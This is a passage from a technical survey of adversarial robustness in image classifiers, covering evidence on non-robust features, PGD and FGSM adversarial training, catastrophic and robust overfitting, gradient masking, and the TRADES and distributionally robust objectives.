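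Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) measured this leakage using ten linear features that provably withstand ℓ2 changes of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on the random-label set with only these features reached 23.5% on the normal test set, and more powerful robust features might reveal further leakage. On the shifted-label set, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% from the shifted-label set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-label set. The medical results are weaker than they look because they lack a shifted-label control.

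Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), used it to relabel the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. On this view, both experiments are a form of distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network learned.

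A half-trained network's mistakes depend on what is in the image. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that it may label a horse as a frog because the background is green, and a new network trained on that label can learn that frogs often appear on green backgrounds. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, chose their target classes without looking at the image, so the information had to come from the perturbation. Distillation also doesn't explain why a new network learns almost nothing from the examples some attacks produce, even though their labels match the first network's predictions just as well.

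### Attacks that carry no usable signal

Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with both ordinary attacks and the ones designed not to transfer, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The new networks gave these answers on the normal test images:

| Attack used to build the training set | Predicts the true label | Predicts the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

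The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from Nakkiran's perturbations, so it learned the visible content instead. Yet the attack had fooled its target network almost every time. Nearly every image therefore has a perturbation within the standard budget that exploits a fault, and for many images ordinary PGD finds another that changes a useful feature.

The first row also qualifies the original result. Nakkiran's network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations, while the network of Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse. How much a network relies on fragile features evidently depends on the attack and the training settings, so the 43.7% does not measure how much normal networks rely on them.

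Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one epoch, which suggests that the vulnerability came from bending the decision boundary around the mislabelled images.

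In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR and identified fitting such labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. However, removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

### Whether the features belong to the images

If non-robust features are properties of the images, they should be useful to any method that learns from images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. They filtered the training images by the same procedure as the robustified set, using either a robust or an ordinary network. After training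 each method on these images, they added a linear classifier and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on the original images.

Every method kept at least 79.1% of its normal accuracy with robust features, but the worst kept only 30.7% with non-robust features. Attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

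That conclusion is compatible with most of what Ilyas and colleagues claimed. They define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, and training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern just because it predicts them. But the result counts against describing non-robust features as a fixed property of the photographs that any learner will pick up, since the ones a network uses depend on what it is trained to do.

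Architecture also affects which images a standard network misclassifies. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unmodified ImageNet images that an adversarially trained network classifies correctly and a standard one does not. They attribute these errors to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. For a ResNet-50, there were 2,140 such images out of 50,000, and the share stayed between 3% and 5.3% across the networks they tested. But when the lists of such images for two different architectures were combined, usually less than 15% of the images were on both.

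Cropping 2% off the edges removed 738 images from the ResNet-50's list and added 873 others. Any two networks will disagree about some borderline images, so part of this turnover may be unrelated to non-robust features. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that the misleading patterns almost never worked outside their original setting. When they transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image onto another picture, the wrong prediction carried over only 0.17% of the time.

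### Sorting attacks by what they exploit

Ilyas and colleagues showed that some attacks change useful features, and Nakkiran that others don't. Crawford and colleagues try to measure the mix with their retrained copies of the attacked network. If f̄ is the copies' average output, the score of an attack is

JS( f̄(x), f̄(x + δ) ) / ρ,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if two sets of class probabilities are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two normal images, one from the original class and one from the target class. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A score near 0 marks a fault of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

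The measure was also tested on non-transferring attacks built with Nakkiran's method, which score low by design. Networks trained on these attacks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, only 3.9% of the non-transferring attacks still produced the target class, and 85.7% returned to the correct one. Of the ordinary attacks, 95.1% still produced the target class. This second test gives the measure some support that doesn't depend on transfer.

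The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.05, followed by the network's robust accuracy:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.4%; 66.5% | 32.3%; 3.7% | 10.4%; 0.7% | 0.1%; 0.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 9.2%; 79.1% | 8.0%; 7.5% | 1.8%; 0.7% | 0.0%; 0.6% |
| Standard, robustified images | – | 27.8%; 42.2% | 22.6%; 9.3% | 6.4%; 2.0% |
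| Adversarial | – | – | 29.8%; 78.8% | 26.1%; 61.6% |

The standard network's faults remain at 8/255, because an attacker with that budget can still make any change that 1/255 allows. Nakkiran's attack finds them easily at that budget. The fall from 51.4% to 0.1% shows only that PGD, with a larger budget, also changes features that the copies share. The figure fell similarly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.7% at 16/255.

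Sharpness-aware minimisation provides a test by intervention. It resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the network's weights instead of its input:

minimise over w: E[ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v; x, y) ].

Crawford and colleagues tried a method that favours weights for which the loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, because the loss around low-scoring attacks forms a sharp dip. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the method cut the share of such attacks from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, but it gave no protection at 8/255.

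Earlier work had suggested that sharpness-aware minimisation teaches networks more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ change that would fool a network through features it shared with its copies. The average was 0.013, or about 3 brightness levels, with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 0.051 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore removes faults but leaves the features as fragile as before. This is good evidence that repairing faults will not by itself make a network robust.

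### Why robustified images fall short

A network trained on robustified images had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. This test is much harder than the original ℓ2 attacks, since a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Li and colleagues also found limited robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is the standard measure of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

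Only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05, which suggests that faults explain little of the remaining weakness, even though the filter should have removed the fragile features. Crawford and colleagues then used the new network as the filter for another training set. The resulting images resembled those made with an ordinary network, so fragile features had apparently returned.

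*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that robust features are made up of useful but fragile parts, so a network can learn the parts without the whole, and it provides some evidence for this. It took networks trained on shifted labels, which should have learned only fragile features, and tested them on robustified images, which should contain only robust ones. The networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the ImageNet version, about twice the chance rate, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, just above the 10% expected by chance.

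Crawford and colleagues' percentages are best read as rough estimates, because they come from four extra copies per network, one kind of attack (PGD with 100 steps), one type of architecture and two datasets of small images. Crawford's team also acknowledges that attacks probably lie on a continuum between the two types, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. A high score doesn't prove that an attack changed a useful pattern in the data, because interference between features in superposition can also make attacks transfer, as Stevinson and colleagues found.

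### What would separate the explanations

Both useful fragile features and faults in individual networks clearly exist, and neither side of the 2019 exchange denies this. A shortage of data also fits the feature-based account. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training discards the information in fragile features, so it should need more examples to do well.

The wrong-label experiments can't settle the harder question of whether fragile features come from the data or from the way networks learn. In feature averaging, for example, training causes the fragility, since a robust classifier exists for the same data. Yet the cluster centres that an attacker adds to the input do predict the other class, so a second network could learn from them. The experiment would succeed even though the data doesn't make fragility unavoidable.

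A better test would keep the photographs and the clean accuracy fixed and change only how the network learns or is built, without training on adversarial examples. If high accuracy depends on fragile patterns in the data, every network that reaches it should be about equally easy to attack through shared features. If training turns robust patterns into fragile features, some other procedure should reach the same accuracy with features that withstand much larger changes. Widening a layer to reduce superposition would test the superposition explanation in the same way. Researchers could use Nakkiran's attack on each network to track the faults specific to that network separately.

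Sharpness-aware minimisation is the closest thing so far to a test of the competing explanations. With this training procedure, the smallest change needed to attack through shared features stayed at 0.013. That favours the explanation that the vulnerability comes from the data, but this is only one alternative procedure, and it was not designed to target averaging or superposition.

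## Adversarial training step by step

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples, whichever explanation of them is right, is to include the attack in the training objective. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues generalised the idea and used a stronger attack. Most later work builds on their version.

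### Stating the attack first

Many earlier defences modified the network or tried to detect altered inputs, and their inventors tested them on the attacks known at the time. Mądry and colleagues objected that nobody could tell which other attacks such a defence would stop. They proposed to fix the perturbation set Δ first and then look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

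The quantity being minimised is the adversarial risk. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is small for some input, no change in Δ can fool the model there, even one found by an attack not yet invented. This guarantee applies only to changes in Δ and requires the true maximum, not just the best perturbation an attack happens to find.

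Mądry and colleagues trace the formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work under the worst values of uncertain data, was also decades old when two groups applied similar objectives to neural networks in 2015. Both groups replaced the loss with a linear approximation because they thought the inner problem was too hard to solve. One reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so the 70% was the result of a weak attack.

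### One update by hand

Take a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no constant term, and an example x = (0.5, 0.2) with label y = +1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the logistic loss is 0.371. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1.

1. **Attack.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.31). FGSM keeps only the signs and multiplies them by ε, so δ = (−0.1, 0.1) and the attacked input is (0.4, 0.3).
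2. **Loss.** The margin falls to 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. The margin has dropped by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3, as the formula for linear classifiers predicts.
3. **Update.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the attacked input, is (−0.151, −0.113). A gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to (2.151, −0.887).

The worst-case margin is now 0.594 and the worst-case loss is 0.439. An ordinary update on the clean input would have given weights of (2.155, −0.938) and a worst-case margin of 0.581. The two updates differ mainly in the second weight. The attack raised the second input value from 0.2 to 0.3, so the adversarial update shrank the negative weight on it almost twice as much as the ordinary update would have.

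For a linear model, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The ℓ1 penalty applies however confident the model is, while the effect of the subtracted term fades once the margins are large enough for the loss to be near zero. On MNIST they could train networks adversarially with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error.

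### From one step to many

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with several smaller ones, each of which follows this rule:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" is the projection for an ℓ∞ budget, which reduces any change larger than ε in either direction to ±ε. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a colour value that starts 5 levels above the original and keeps a positive gradient moves to 7 levels above, then to 9, which the projection reduces to 8.

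The full training loop repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Apply the PGD step N times with the network's weights fixed.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and update the weights.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack has to run again each time an image is used in training, because a perturbation that fooled the network in the previous epoch may not fool it now.

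Training on random noise protects a classifier much less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with every pixel randomly changed by ±ε, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### What Danskin's theorem licenses

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. The mathematical justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in Δ. If Δ is compact (closed and bounded, for a set like an ℓ∞ box), g is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

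∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights as usual. A very small change in the weights may also change the worst perturbation, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss because δ* already maximises it.

Deep networks violate all of these conditions except the one on Δ. ReLUs have a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and more general versions of the theorem cover such functions.

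PGD also finds only approximate, local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update at least reduces the maximum loss over that region. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply and rely on the method's practical success. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a poor inner solution can give a useless update direction, such as a zero gradient.

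The third gap turned out to be an error. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, the theorem gives only the rate of change of φ in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over the tied δ of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

Mądry and colleagues inferred that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. They proved only that the worst-case loss rises along that gradient, and it may rise in the opposite direction too. Suppose two perturbations tie and their weight gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −2). A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 2η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

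Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the inference in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and showed that no learning rate avoids the problem. Cevher adds, in a talk on this line of work called *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, that PGD runs from different starting points typically end at clearly different perturbations with nearly equal losses. Exact ties may be rare, but near ties can cause the same problem when the steps are not tiny.

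On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' corrected method improves robustness faster early in training. However, they report that ordinary PGD training does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations), and that current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard update is therefore mostly empirical.

Adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge either, even in simple cases. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023). If the attacker and classifier take turns playing their best responses, they may never converge, much like the spammer and the filter in the 2004 study by Dalvi and colleagues. Yet the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which the classifier is robust.

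### How close PGD comes to the worst case

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, so PGD might easily miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget, so there are many different perturbations, but they are about equally damaging.

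"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients. It compares this with cryptography, which also protects only against attackers with limited computing power. The paper acknowledges that its experiment can't rule out a much worse perturbation in a small region that gradient-based search doesn't reach.

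Robust accuracy can be calculated exactly for small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, adversarially trained a small MNIST network and used integer programming to determine which test images had any adversarial example at ε = 0.1. Robust accuracy was 97.7% when measured with PGD and 96.7% when calculated exactly. At ε = 0.3, or on larger datasets, the exact calculation was too slow to finish.

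### The original results

These are the main results that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for their adversarially trained networks:

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack was PGD, with 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images but only 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and invited other researchers to attack both networks.

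The MNIST network's robustness came partly from thresholding pixels, which suits MNIST. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each compared single pixels with a threshold, so a change to a dark pixel had no effect if the pixel stayed below the threshold. This resembles the rounding that helped Schmidt and colleagues on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

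Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but gave every image the same class when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues argue that separating whole boxes around the training points takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. The modest gain in robust accuracy suggests that size was not the main limitation on CIFAR-10, at least in this range.

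### What an update costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does an ordinary training update. An update with 7-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, and an update with FGSM takes twice as much.

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each backward pass twice, to update both the weights and the perturbation. It trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM but started it from a random perturbation. They also adopted two general techniques for fast training, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. They compared the time needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

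| Method | Original recipe | With the fast-training techniques |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | – | 6.3 minutes |

Most of the speed-up came from the general techniques, which helped PGD even more than the "free" method. The one-step attack made training about three times faster on top of that. PGD was still the better defence when given more time, with 50.7% robust accuracy after 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% after 12 minutes for the best one-step version.

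Memory is the bigger constraint for large pretrained models. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) found that 5% of the weights in a vision transformer received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating only those weights matched or beat the robust accuracy of full adversarial training on that model. This saves memory but not computation, because each update still requires calculating the full gradient.

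### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Training against FGSM can appear to succeed while giving no protection against PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images but 0.0% of PGD images. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones (90.3%), a sign that it had adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

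Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that it happens abruptly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They also measured the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Before the collapse, the loss was nearly linear within the budget, and FGSM found close to the worst perturbation. Afterwards, the gradient at the clean image gave almost no information about the loss in the rest of the box. One-step training minimises the loss only at the point FGSM picks, and a network can achieve this by bending its loss surface so that FGSM picks a harmless point.

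The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues thought their random start prevented the collapse by making the perturbations more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that variety was not what mattered. When they forced PGD's perturbations into the corners of the box, where every value changes by the full ε, robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. A random start also makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it in the range where the linear approximation holds. With training stopped at the best point, plain FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, compared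 with 45.6% for the random start. The random start failed at larger budgets, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower, removing much of its speed advantage. *SORA* (2026) lists many later fixes, including larger random starts and step sizes that adapt to each image.

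Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values to the collapsed ones. Along this line, robustness fell by 69–77% but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so the one-step objective does not push the weights back.

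The running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan resets the weights to that average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with a one-step method that also penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, the reset prevented the collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, this combination slightly outperformed multi-step training with about half the computation. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses robustness too.

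### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly. Longer training rarely harms test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that it can harm robust accuracy in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling.

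Robust error rose on every dataset tested. It went from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise more gradual but did not prevent it, and neither did smaller or larger networks.

The most effective simple remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. For a smaller network, that version had 46.9% robust test error, close to the 46.7% minimum reached during training. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from the choice of when to stop. With early stopping, plain PGD training produced networks as robust as those trained with TRADES, a method with a different objective that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance.

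Standard penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, lowered robust error further, to 40.2%. This fits the view of Schmidt and colleagues that CIFAR-10 has too few images for learning robustness.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) partly blames the loss that the attacker maximises. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification with several classes, depends only on the probability given to the true class. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class at 40% and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while another leaves it at 48% and gives a single wrong class 52%. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.73), but only the second causes an error. In the paper's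 method, the attacker instead maximises how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the true one, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy. Cevher's learning curves for this method on CIFAR-10 show no robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting may share a cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that in both cases networks lose features shared by several classes. That is a correlation, though, and the two problems respond to different remedies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting over 200 epochs, but robustness still declined slightly with longer training.

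### Gradients that mislead the attack

After catastrophic overfitting, a network looks robust when tested with FGSM. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy rose to 86% even when measured with three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them. Biggio and colleagues observed it in 2013, when flat scores made neural malware detectors look harder to evade than they were.

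A defence can cause gradient masking without changing any predictions. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM moves the input to the earlier linear classifier, with w = (2, −1), to (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the classifier makes an error. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the clean margin rises to 800, and the gradient of the logistic loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input when started from the clean point, and the classifier appears robust. An attacker who follows the gradient of the score instead of the loss still causes the error in one step.

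Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that such effects were common in published defences. They examined defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine relied on misleading gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the main causes:

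- **Shattered gradients:** an operation such as rounding the input has no useful derivative, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence changes the input or network at random, so the gradient differs each time.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients:** the defence runs the input through a network many times, and the gradient becomes huge or disappears on the way back.

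Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each of these. One warning sign is an attack that works better without access to the network than with it, since full access can only help a competent attacker. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of misleading gradients. Many researchers came to use five such signs as a test that a defence had to pass, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the test and still appear robust because of misleading gradients.

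Researchers who tested their own defences also had to choose the attack's settings, and weak settings made a defence look more robust than it was. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 40 PGD steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 restarts lowered measured robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of this choice. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth tries random square patches of colour and uses no gradients, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

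According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein re-evaluated most of the recently published defences and found that standard PGD training was the most robust, apart from versions that used extra unlabelled data. Other defences had appeared to improve on it because their robustness had been overestimated. This gave researchers good reason to distrust results from weaker tests, and AutoAttack became the usual basis for comparing defences. Its result is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since an attack designed for a particular defence may find adversarial examples that AutoAttack's four general attacks miss.

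## Other objectives that replace average error

PGD training gives no direct control over how much clean accuracy a model loses. TRADES addresses this by adding an adjustable weight to the objective. PGD training also lowers the loss only on the perturbations that an attack finds, which may not be the worst ones. Other methods address this either by making the worst perturbation easy to find or by proving a limit on the damage it can do.

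### TRADES and the boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation (including no change at all) makes the classifier wrong. For each such input, the classifier is either already wrong on the unmodified version, or right on it but close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push the input across. The first case is natural error and the second is boundary error. No input can be in both groups, so

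R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a natural error of 12.7%. Its boundary error was at least 41.5%, based on the strongest attack tested.

Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that the two terms, natural error and boundary error, can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. The Bayes classifier has no natural error but a boundary error of 100%, because an allowed perturbation can always move an input into the next strip. A classifier that always answers +1 has 50% natural error and no boundary error. The example illustrates the arithmetic better than the problem with images, because a perturbation that crosses into the next strip also changes the true label.

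TRADES minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second replaces the label with the model's own output on the clean input, so it penalises any change in the output, whether or not the original answer was right. With β = 0, the objective is ERM. A very large β favours a model that gives every input the same answer.

Training finds δ with PGD, starting from a little random noise because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image. The second term needs no labels, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images. When the model misclassifies a training image, however, the second term reinforces the wrong answer, and only the first term pushes the model towards the right one.

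Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255):

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy gets worse as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 percentage points and increases robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points and increases robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, raising β over the same range increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

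On a larger CIFAR-10 network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under a similar attack. PGD training with early stopping achieves about the same robustness as TRADES, so the more lasting advantage of TRADES is that β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for binary classification with losses such as the logistic loss, the two terms of the objective give an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. The bound doesn't certify a trained network, because calculating it requires the true inner maximum, which PGD may not find.

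### Distributionally robust optimisation

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the inner problem easier by giving the attacker a different kind of budget. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution P that is close to the data distribution D:

min over θ of max over P with W(P, D) ≤ ρ of E_P[ L(f(x), y) ].

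W is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average penalty for turning one distribution into the other by moving probability. Here, the penalty for moving an input is the square of the ℓ2 distance, and the penalty for changing a label is infinite.

An attacker who moves each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most √ρ shifts the whole distribution by at most ρ, measured by average squared distance. Protection against all distribution shifts of up to ρ therefore also covers this attacker. The converse is false, because an attacker limited only on average can move some inputs further than √ρ by moving others less.

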